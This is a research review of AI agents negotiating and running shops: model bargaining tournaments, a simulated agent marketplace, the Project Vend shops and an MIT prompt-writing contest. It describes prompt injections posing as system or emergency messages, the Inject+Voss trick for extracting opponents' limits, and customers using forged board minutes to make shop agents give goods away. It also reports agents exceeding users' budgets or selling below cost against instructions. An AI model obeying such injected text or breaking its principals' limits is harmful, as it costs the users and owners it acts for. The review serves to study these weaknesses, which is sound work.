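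Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This time the researchers set the instructions themselves, so the result depends on which instructions they tried rather than on which participants happened to want a tough agent. Prompts can matter a great deal when every agent runs on the same model and people compete to write the best prompt, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

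The main problem in the book market was that the agents knew too little about their owners. Participants had ranked ten books, and Anthropic tested how well an agent could reproduce the ranking after its five-minute chat. It ordered 61 percent of pairs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. An agent with so little information can bargain competently and still buy the wrong book. In a more obvious case from the earlier Project Deal, an agent bought a participant the same snowboard they already owned.

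No opponent gains from losses of this kind, and a better bargainer would not prevent them. They also make exploitation harder to measure with real people, because a disappointing trade may result from either a tough counterpart or a short interview. Simulations avoid the problem by giving each agent an exact price limit.

### Overspending and sales below cost

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate sales of electronics, vehicles and property with real retail prices. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew GPT-4o's estimate of the wholesale cost. Each model played every other as both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the seller's cost, where no price could suit both sides.

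To measure the financial effect of unequal strength, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. When DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 6.1 percent off the retail price. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 percent more than this baseline. Weak sellers did much worse, selling to DeepSeek-R1 at prices 7 to 14 percent below the baseline.

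The second figure is a fall in price, because it is calculated from the average payment, although the paper describes it as a fall in the seller's earnings. Profit falls by a larger percentage. If a seller's costs are 80 percent of its usual price, a 14 percent price cut removes 70 percent of its profit. The average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million, so property sales dominate the comparison and the dollar averages are a poor guide to sales of phones or laptops.

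Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9 percent as a seller. For GPT-3.5 the rates were 6.3 and 5.8 percent. The newer models did better, though not in order of strength. GPT-4o-mini went over budget in 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.7 percent for o3, the best bargainer in the study. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of the research by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a buyer with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

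Several of the weaker models also sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budgets were generous. In the transcripts, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, a question an opponent can think of without practice. The buyer answered, although its prompt told it not to reveal its budget unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to that budget, and the buyer accepted it.

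Even buyers that did not reveal their budgets bargained less when those budgets were larger. Average discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom, because buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first offer below their limit. Deng and colleagues had earlier found that Gemini agents also treated a limit as a target. A user who sets a high limit as a precaution may therefore pay more.

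### A tournament among five models

The largest comparison comes from Bergemann and colleagues, whose bargaining software and prompts the first section described. In their round-robin tournament, each of five models bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Those figures match the analysis that Yale publicised in December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), although the models date from 2025.

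The table covers the 400 listings with an agreement zone. It gives each model's average share of the surplus in percent, first for completed deals only, then with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | Buyer, deals only | Buyer, all talks | Seller, deals only | Seller, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
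| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 57.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 21.0 | 57.6 | 54.7 |

Replacing the worst buyer with the best, against the same five sellers, raised the buyer's gain by 25 percent of the surplus. In the chair sale from the first section, that would be about 10 of the 40 at stake. Replacing the worst seller with the best raised the seller's gain by 28 percent of the surplus. These differences are large for agents that had never practised, although training against a frozen copy moved prices further in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, which used different goods and rules.

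o3's method was simple. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, while the other four opened at about twice theirs, and it then made large concessions to close the deal. As a buyer it conceded less than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite as a buyer, giving ground quickly and ending talks early. This didn't even get it more deals: it closed 86 percent of its purchases, compared with 98 percent for o3. Against o3 as the seller, Flash kept 11.6 percent of the surplus, while a second copy of o3 kept 32.3 percent. The seller was the same in both cases, so the difference of about 21 points comes from the buyer's own play.

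Weak buyers got the smallest share of the surplus on cheap goods. Flash got 17 percent when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30 percent when it was in the highest fifth. o3's share stayed between 44 and 50 percent throughout.

On the other 200 listings, which had no agreement zone, most models almost always refused to deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 11.5 percent of these negotiations and Flash in 9.5 percent. Averaged over all sellers, o3 got the seller to accept a loss in 5 percent of cases, and no other buyer did so in more than 0.4 percent. The sellers' prompts explicitly forbade such deals and told them to calculate their gain before accepting, but some still gave in to hard bargaining from o3, which had never encountered them before.

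### Whether general ability brings bargaining skill

The evidence that stronger models get better deals comes mainly from comparisons within one company's models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions generally got better prices as both buyer and seller. In Project Deal, Opus did better than the weaker Haiku, and both are made by Anthropic.

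Comparisons across companies are less consistent. In the tournament, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second in both roles, but the order of the other three models depended on the role. DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller, while Flash was last as a buyer and nearly level with GPT-4.1 as a seller. If bargaining skill simply followed general ability, the order should be the same in both roles. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that performance depends on behavioural strategy and is "not an inherent property of model scale".

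In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had a varied set of leading models play a sale, a multi-turn ultimatum game and a resource exchange in Bianchi and colleagues' NegotiationArena. Each model settled into its own pattern, although their strategies should have become more alike if better reasoning led models towards rational bargaining. Some models consistently earned more than their counterparts. These results are compatible with strong models winning, but they count against the idea that strong models win because they have all found the right way to play.

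*LLM Rationalis?* found a similar pattern when it compared four leading models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The people adjusted to the situation, while the models anchored at the extremes of the agreement zone regardless of their leverage, which suggests habit more than calculation.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, offer the most detailed evidence on how ability affects negotiation. They adapted exercises from business-school negotiation courses and ranked 13 models by playing them against each other, correcting statistically for role and for who spoke first. In plain price haggling, GPT-5 was the clear leader, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a generally strong model, lagged behind. A language-model judge found that Sonnet lied in about half of these negotiations, so reluctance to lie does not explain its weaker performance.

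Arithmetic accuracy doesn't explain the ranking either. GPT-5.2 got all its calculations right and GPT-4.1 only 5.4 percent, but several models that calculated almost as badly as GPT-4.1 ranked in the middle.

PieArena also measured how much of the possible joint surplus two copies of the same model found in a job negotiation over several terms. Pairs of business students averaged 87 percent, while GPT-5 reached 96 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 only 80 percent. Yet Opus was among the leading models when different models competed over several issues, so it was better at getting its share of a deal than at finding one that suited both sides.

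The same study tested GPT-5 against students who had just finished a negotiation course. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60 percent of the surplus, though the students were always the sellers, so the role may account for some of that. In a hiring negotiation over several issues, the students took 54 percent, a lead too small to distinguish from chance. In that exercise the roles varied, the students had received extra coaching, and GPT-5 used additional software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round.

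That software helped the weaker models most. With it, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the student pairs in the job negotiation, and Opus rose from 80 to 90 percent of the possible surplus. In competition over several issues, ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh, while GPT-5 and the other leaders gained little. The weaker models could evidently bargain better than they did by default, and prompting them to keep notes and plan brought out some of that ability without using any knowledge of the particular opponent.

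Differences in set-up can also change a model's apparent skill. o3 closed more deals than any other model in the tournament, but in the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues it closed fewer than average at every budget level. The tournament's prompts gave detailed advice on when to concede, while the other study deliberately kept its prompts basic. o3 bargained hard in both, but the advice may have helped it concede in time to close deals.

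The two sides therefore disagree partly because they address different questions. Within a model family, larger models usually bargain better. Between models of roughly similar strength, habits such as how high to open and how fast to concede seem to matter more than size, and these habits can change without making the model larger. Small models trained specifically to bargain have since beaten much larger ones.

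## Simulated marketplaces and shops run by AI agents

A seller in a market can profit not only by haggling well, as it must in one-to-one bargaining, but also by getting chosen over its rivals. It can answer first, appear higher on the page or describe its goods in words that a particular buyer model favours. Researchers have measured these effects in simulated markets. Evidence also comes from real shops run by Claude models, where customers tried to persuade the models to give away stock.

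### How an agent market works

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. Customer agents look for a meal from a Mexican restaurant or a contractor for home work, and business agents answer them. The researchers, nearly all at Microsoft, used synthetic customers, menus and prices. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

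A customer's agent first searches for businesses and receives their names and short descriptions. It can then message any number of them to ask about dishes, prices and amenities such as parking. A business can reply with ordinary text or with a formal proposal that lists items, quantities and prices. To buy, the customer's agent sends a payment that names the proposal it accepts. Replies arrive one at a time, so the agent can pay before every business it contacted has replied.

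The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of the order to the customer and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The order is worth $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with both amenities gains the customer $12, while paying $10 at one without live music loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all completed purchases, or in bargaining terms the buyers' total surplus. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates some losses, since a real diner would get something out of a meal without music.

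With ordinary keyword search, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than picking either a random business or the cheapest one among those with the right items. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. These agents could evidently ask the right questions and buy sensibly when given a good shortlist.

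Agents did worse with longer lists of search results. As the number of results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, even though no business in this test was trying to mislead anyone. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. But Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, and its results declined too, so too little searching can't fully explain the decline. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists talk to more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

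### Accepting the first proposal

The researchers recorded how often customer agents bought from the business whose proposal arrived first, second or third. An agent with no preference for order would choose each a third of the time. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B took the first proposal every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it in 93 percent of purchases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87 percent and GPT-OSS-20B in 80 percent. Qwen3-14B has no figures above zero because it rarely completed a payment.

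Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. For the three models that sometimes bought from the third business, the published purchase rates for the first business are 12 to 14 times those for the third. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent, a lower ratio of 4.5. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made about 15 purchases in each market. With that few purchases, one more sale to the last business would cut Gemini's ratio from 13 to 6. The preference is too strong and consistent to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

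The paper calls this behaviour anchoring, but the agent here stops looking, which is different from the influence of an opening price in the haggling experiments. Zhu, Sun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two-party sales, where buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first offer below their limit.

The test also doesn't show how much the customer loses. In a companion test of search order, the three businesses were identical apart from their place in the list. If the same was true of the proposals, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one. Taking the first offer causes a loss when a better one is still on its way. Welfare fell as lists got longer, which suggests that this happens but doesn't isolate the cause.

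A business needs only a fast server to benefit. It doesn't have to know which model the customer uses, because every model that completed purchases had the same preference. That preference is therefore one of the clearest generic weaknesses in the market experiments, at least among models released up to late 2025.

### Position on the page

Some other preferences differ between models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a mock web shop with two rows of four products. The agents had to choose a good product for a typical person, in categories from toothpaste to washing machines. In 500 scenarios per category, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

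They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying consumer choice. It gives each product j a score U(j) that depends on its features and position, and sets the probability of choosing it at

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))

where the sum covers all eight products. The table applies the fitted scores to eight identical products, so that only position matters. An agent with no preference would choose each place 12.5 percent of the time and the bottom row 50 percent of the time.

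| Buyer | Top row, 1st column | Top row, 2nd | Top row, 3rd | Top row, 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 27 | 23 | 15 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 8 | 20 | 17 | 41 |

All three models prefer the top row, but each has its own favourite column. The subtraction from the first section can be applied to a seller who pays for placement. With Claude as the buyer, a seller in a random place gets 12.5 percent of sales. A seller who has practised on Claude takes the second place in the top row and gets 27 percent. One who has practised on GPT-4.1 takes the top left corner and gets 11 percent, so the whole gain from learning the best place is specific to the target model. Knowing that the top row is better does transfer. A seller who knows only that and picks a random place in the top row gets an average of 19 percent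 from both Claude and GPT-4.1, and 15 percent from Gemini.

By the study's estimates, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113 percent more without Claude Sonnet 4 buying it less often. The figure is 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini. When eight listings were identical except that one was 10 percent cheaper, Claude and Gemini always chose the cheaper one, and GPT-4.1 missed it about 1 percent of the time. Position seems to matter mainly when the products differ in several ways and no choice is obviously best.

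A platform's own badge had an even larger effect on one model. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's share from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini. Labelling a product as sponsored lowered its share slightly with all three. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which tested agents on a realistic shopping site, likewise found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted the agents' choices.

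Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect, which also persisted when they received a plain ranked list instead of a picture of the page. But what a seller learns about a model may soon be out of date. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, and the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Its most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, although the products were the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which had no such update, gave nearly the same results in late September 2025 as in early August.

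In the Microsoft market, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in the search results. The lists had only three businesses, and the agents could question them before buying, so position may have had less influence on the final choice. That test was also much smaller. Qwen3-4B, however, strongly preferred the third business listed, choosing it in 57 percent of restaurant purchases and 67 percent of contractor purchases.

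### Manipulation written in advance

Bansal and colleagues also let a business lie in its description. They compared an honest description with five manipulative ones, which together make up the six strategies in the paper:

- false authority, such as invented restaurant awards and certificates
- false popularity, with made-up customer numbers and reviews
- fear, through warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants
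- a basic prompt injection, which posed as a system instruction to choose this business
- a stronger injection, which posed as an emergency alert and claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating the competitors

The researchers wrote these texts beforehand and did not revise them after seeing how a model responded. The score was the average number of payments, out of three, that the manipulative business received.

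For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score mostly stayed below 1.0. The tactics had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. Gemini resisted all of them except the stronger injection in the restaurant market, where the average number of payments, which seems to refer to payments to the honest businesses, fell to 1.6. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to the manipulator when it used injections. False awards and popularity claims also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

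A customer whose agent pays a dishonest business doesn't necessarily lose out. A restaurant with an invented award may still serve the right dish at the lowest price, and the test results don't include how much surplus customers lost. The injections are more worrying because an agent that follows one buys from the restaurant regardless of what it offers, leaving the customer with no protection against a high price or a missing amenity.

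These results are a lower bound on what manipulation can achieve. GPT-4o lost every sale to text that nobody had tuned against it, so tuning would have gained an attacker little. Sonnet 4.5's resistance is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these five texts failed. A seller with its own copy of the model could keep trying new texts, and later experiments use automated search instead of handwritten tactics.

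### Rewording a listing for one buyer

Allouah and colleagues gave a seller some of that advantage. They had a buyer agent make 200 trial purchases in each category, with the products in random order, and counted how often it chose each product. They then picked one product at random from those that had made any sales. They gave GPT-4.1, acting for the product's seller, a picture of the shop, the product's real features and the sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the title to appeal to the buyer agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The researchers repeated the 200 purchases with the new title and the same page layouts.

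This is a mild form of rehearsal, since the seller studies the target's recorded choices but gets only one attempt. With a new title, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer, but in the rest the share rose by 9 to 24 points.

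For one product, a leather desk pad, most of the gain from a rewritten title did not carry over to other models. After seeing its own purchases of mousepads, GPT-4.1 rewrote the pad's title to put the size, the material and the words "non-slip" and "waterproof" near the front. The new title raised the pad's share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but by only 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini. The Gemini increase was not statistically significant.

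Rehearsal may not account for three quarters or more of the gain. The pad had GPT-4.1's largest gain of any product, so some of that gain was probably luck that would not repeat with another buyer. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the title and did the shopping, and it may be more likely to choose titles written in its own style. The experiment had no seller that rewrote the title without seeing sales figures, so it can't separate the value of the data from that of a competent edit. It also had no title written from Claude's purchases to test on GPT-4.1. The averages across products don't resolve these questions, because the study doesn't make clear whether each buyer saw a title based on its own purchases.

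The new title took sales from other sellers, but it may not have harmed customers, since it contained only true information and could have helped them find a suitable desk pad. The experiment measures how much a seller can influence a buyer agent's choice. That influence is exploitation only if the agent buys a worse or more expensive product than it otherwise would have.

### Shops with improvising customers

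Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a Claude model in charge of a small, real shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was at first a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers in Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built the set-up and restocked the shop.

In the first phase, during the first half of 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. According to Anthropic, employees persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes, and others then used these codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed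 offering them within days.

Some of the losses occurred without any pressure. The steepest fall in the shop's value followed a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also missed a profitable sale when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

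In November 2025, the AI agent Claudius ran a shop for journalists at The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. According to their colleague Joanna Stern, Claudius was strict about the rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced free goods for what was meant to be a single day. Rob Barry, the paper's head of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a company rule he had made up about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius set every price to zero.

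Around the same time, the agent approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

### What the operators changed

For the second phase of its shop, Anthropic moved its agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic also added instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The company added no special defences against manipulation and did not train the model to run a shop.

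Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius became reliable at finding goods and pricing them to make a profit. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, even though they led to higher prices and longer waits. The checks corrected the error of selling below cost, which had lost money even when nobody was trying to cheat.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to enforce financial discipline. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Unlike discounts, both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the chief executive had been little help and possibly a hindrance. Cash ran on the same underlying model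 as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots.

Stricter prompts later reduced the unwise discounts, but by then customers had also begun to tire of asking for them. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management in the same period and had no unaltered shop for comparison, so the extra profit can't be attributed to any single change.

One employee also claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a human employee had won the job. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below their market value. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agent treated customers like friends to please. If so, models from other companies may have the same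 weakness, but only Claude models ran these shops.

After the first week, the newspaper's shop also switched to the improved version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had its own chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused price cuts and special orders. Long then forged a document that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun to the newspaper's staff. She also forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash discussed this with Claudius and accepted the decision, and everything became free again.

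Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that one possible explanation was that the agent's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, may have filled up, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its original goals. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers to customers. Andon Labs continued with the idea, and *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026.

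### What these shops can show about rehearsal

Customers in the shops talked a capable agent into giving away its stock, using only messages and a forged document. Project Deal could not have revealed this weakness because it had no participants trying to exploit the agents.

The newspaper stories don't include a success rate. Dozens of people spent weeks looking for tricks, and the stories naturally describe the ones that worked. The rate might not matter to a shop owner, because one success was enough to make everything free for everyone. But a tactic that works once in several hundred attempts is a different problem from one that works every time, and the two would look much the same in an article.

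These customers did practise in a sense, because Claudius kept dealing with people who had just tried to trick it, and they lost only time when an attempt failed. They could also learn from each other in a shared Slack channel. However, they practised on the real shop rather than a copy, and kept what they gained along the way. Nobody measured what a first-time customer could get from Claudius, so the effect of practice can't be calculated.

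Long's 140 messages could have worked in two ways. She may have been searching for an argument that this model would accept, in which case someone who already knew the argument could have succeeded with the first message. Or the length of the conversation may have weakened the effect of the agent's instructions, as the context-window explanation would suggest. In that case, the winning message would have failed as an opening line, and any patient customer could have succeeded without learning anything about Claude.

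Long's success against the second version is ambiguous in the same way. She had already spent hours with Claudius when it ran on an older model, and may have learned that it deferred to official-looking claims. But people have long used forged board minutes to deceive human clerks too, and Stern credits Long's knowledge of corporate coups. To separate these explanations, someone who had never dealt with Claudius would have to invent an attack on a fresh copy of the shop, and Long would have to try hers on a copy running another company's model.

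## The MIT negotiation competition

In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held an online competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiation agents. Under the rules, entrants tested their prompts, learned how their agents did against other entrants' agents and revised the prompts before a final. The organisers, Vaccaro and colleagues, released a first paper in March 2025 and published their results in the journal PNAS in 2026.

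Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the contest compared prompts, not models. In Project Deal, by contrast, untested instructions had made no measurable difference.

### Prompts, practice and scoring

The organisers began each agent's instructions with a sentence telling the model to pretend it knew nothing about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. They then added the agent's role, the facts of the case and the entrant's own prompt. In pilot tests, the opening sentence made agents follow entrants' prompts much more faithfully. The organisers chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts faithfully, and they set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to a low 0.20.

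These choices suit a contest between prompts, but they may also have made the agents easier to exploit than the same model in ordinary use. A model that closely follows its own side's instructions may also follow an opponent's, and telling it to forget everything about negotiation could make it less cautious than usual.

| Round | Cases open for practice | Scored cases | Agents | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
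| Preliminary | Used lamp | Used table (undisclosed) | 254 | 64,262 |
| Final | Used lamp, rental contract | Used chair, rental contract, job contract (undisclosed) | 197 | 115,836 |

In the practice environment, entrants could write several prompts and watch the resulting agents negotiate with each other. After the preliminary round, they received feedback on their agent's performance and then had five days to experiment and submit a final prompt.

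In each scored case, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so each finalist took part in 392 negotiations per case. The two rounds together included 180,098 negotiations. The first version of the paper reported about 120,000, which is close to the number in the final alone.

The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created for both sides, the impression they left on their counterparts and the number of turns they took. The organisers also gave prizes for individual measures. The University of Georgia School of Law reports that its student Allison Brown won first place for value created.

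### What practice could carry over

Entrants practised only on GPT-4o-mini and then faced the same model in the competition. They were all prepared opponents, and each agent was also a target for the others. Nobody had practised on the chair or the job contract, so the final tested whether their preparation transferred to new scenarios. It could not test transfer to another model, so it can't supply the aU of the first section.

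In the chair sale, the seller could return the chair to a furniture store for $40 and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, which left an agreement zone of $80 for them to divide. Agents gained an average of $27.64 per negotiation, counting failed talks as zero. The average was below $40, half of the zone, because about a third of the talks failed. The worst agent averaged $9.80 and the best $49.13, which shows how much a prompt could matter.

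The best agent beat the average by 27 percent of the surplus, roughly the difference Bergemann and colleagues found when they replaced the worst buyer model with the best. But this was the best of 197 prompts, and most were much closer together. The standard deviation was $4.59, or 6 percent of the surplus. Luck explains little of the spread, since in the organisers' simulations 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winners consistently.

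The weakest agents can't stand in for an unprepared opponent, because not every entrant was trying to win. One entrant's entire prompt told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. A fair baseline (a0) would have been GPT-4o-mini with the facts of the case and no negotiation advice, playing the same 196 opponents.

Some prompts were also tailored too closely to a particular scenario, although the organisers had warned against this. The prompt for Mr. Nice Guy, an extremely polite agent, included a plan to get a table for free by promising to find students who would buy more tables. In one published negotiation from the final, Mr. Nice Guy was selling a chair. It did not use the plan and settled for $80, the midpoint between the two reservation prices.

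It is unknown how much of the benefit of preparation was lost when agents moved to new cases. Agents reached a deal in 69 percent of the job negotiations, which they had not practised, and in 63 percent of the rental negotiations, which they had. The rental case was probably just harder, since it took about 20 exchanges on average, compared with about 13 for the job contract.

### Inject+Voss

Inject+Voss, the most successful manipulator in the contest, combined a prompt injection with a tactic from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It first asked for an offer on every term. It then sent a fixed message that misrepresented who would see the answer, meant to trick the other agent into listing its fallback offers, down to the last one it would make. If the other agent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the final offer on the list. Otherwise, it answered each new offer with the same question, which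 pushed the other agent to improve its terms, and accepted only when the offers stopped changing.

In a chair sale that Vaccaro and colleagues published, the buyer first offered $100. After the injection, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and the seller, Inject+Voss, accepted $120. The seller got the entire $80 surplus, so the buyer did no better than it would have by buying from the store.

Taivo Pungas, an executive at Pactum, which sells negotiation software, wrote the agent. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, he describes working by trial and error with only a text box. He struggled even to get the agent to send a message word for word. He tried, without success, to convince other agents that they had already offered a good price and to trigger the habits that safety training gives a model.

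Simpler requests worked. When Pungas's agent claimed to have lost track of the other agent's offers and asked for a reminder, the other agent often gave an answer close to its real limit. Another method was to propose steadily worse terms while adding absurd extras, such as bags of crisps or wedding invitations, until the other agent revealed its minimum and accepted it. Pungas also noticed that agents tended to honour an offer once they had disclosed it, and that many talks failed because the two sides never discussed some of the terms. His final prompt used both observations.

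Pungas won the prize for most value claimed, although the published analysis ranks his agent second on that measure. His account suggests that rehearsal mattered, because he could not tell in advance which tricks would work, but also that he did not have to search for long. At least two different ways of asking for the limit succeeded, and a person could think of either without ever seeing GPT-4o-mini. A seller in the experiments of Zhu, Sun and colleagues got buyers to reveal their budgets just by asking. A winner's recollection is weak evidence of how easily such tricks can be found, though, because it leaves out entrants who tried similar ones and failed.

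Targets often revealed their limits without being tricked. In all six chair negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues published, the buyer mentioned the store's $120 price in its first message to argue for a discount. Two of the sellers volunteered that the store would give them only $40. Citing a rival price is a normal bargaining move, but here it revealed the buyer's exact limit. The injection may therefore have added little information in the chair sale, but it did turn a limit the buyer had mentioned into an offer the seller could accept.

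The competition's software may also have caused part of the weakness. According to Pungas, it passed all negotiation messages to the model as ordinary user messages with role labels. An opponent's text therefore reached the model in the same form as its own user's instructions normally do. An agent whose software clearly marks the other side's words as outside material might have resisted better. Newer models might have too, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the handwritten injections in Microsoft's simulated market.

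### What the counterparts' ratings measured

Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12th percentile in its counterparts' ratings of the dealings. This hurt its overall ranking, which balanced those ratings against value claimed. Vaccaro and colleagues take the low rating as a sign that exploitation damages relationships, as it does between people.

Their own regressions suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a low average rating mostly means an agent's talks often broke down. After a completed chair sale, agents gave an average rating of about 5.7, and the ratings varied by only about 0.15. Across all chair negotiations the average was 4.96, which implies a rating of about 3.4 when talks failed. Agents therefore gave nearly the same rating after almost any deal and a much lower one after no deal. Takenami and colleagues likewise found buyers that were more satisfied after paying an inflated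 price.

This makes the ratings a poor way for users to find out that their agent has been exploited. The organisers tested the method by having a separate model read transcripts of human participants' negotiations and predict how those participants had rated them. The predictions had a correlation of 0.576 with the actual ratings. That is a reasonable match, but it doesn't show that the competing agents could tell a bad price from a good one.

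### The overall winner

The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, required a long written analysis before bargaining, covering the agent's role and goals, the importance of each item, acceptable prices, a walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. From this the agent had to write a strategy with an opening stance, a plan for concessions and a bottom line. The agent also had to keep these notes from its opponent and let the other side name the first price.

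In one chair sale, NegoMate was the seller, and its notes replaced its reservation price, the $40 that the store would pay, with a floor of $100. The buyer opened at $80 and the two settled at $100, which gave NegoMate $60 of the $80 surplus. The notes would have been valuable to an opponent, which is presumably why the author wanted them hidden.

In the final, NegoMate came first in points earned, second in counterparts' ratings and third in value created (99th percentile). The value-created score should be read with the same caution as the ratings, because most of the difference between agents came from how often they closed a deal. Completed job contracts were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together and typically varied by only 2 percent, while completed rental contracts varied by about 5 percent. NegoMate's first place in points is more informative, since an agent earns points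 both by closing deals and by getting a good share of each one.

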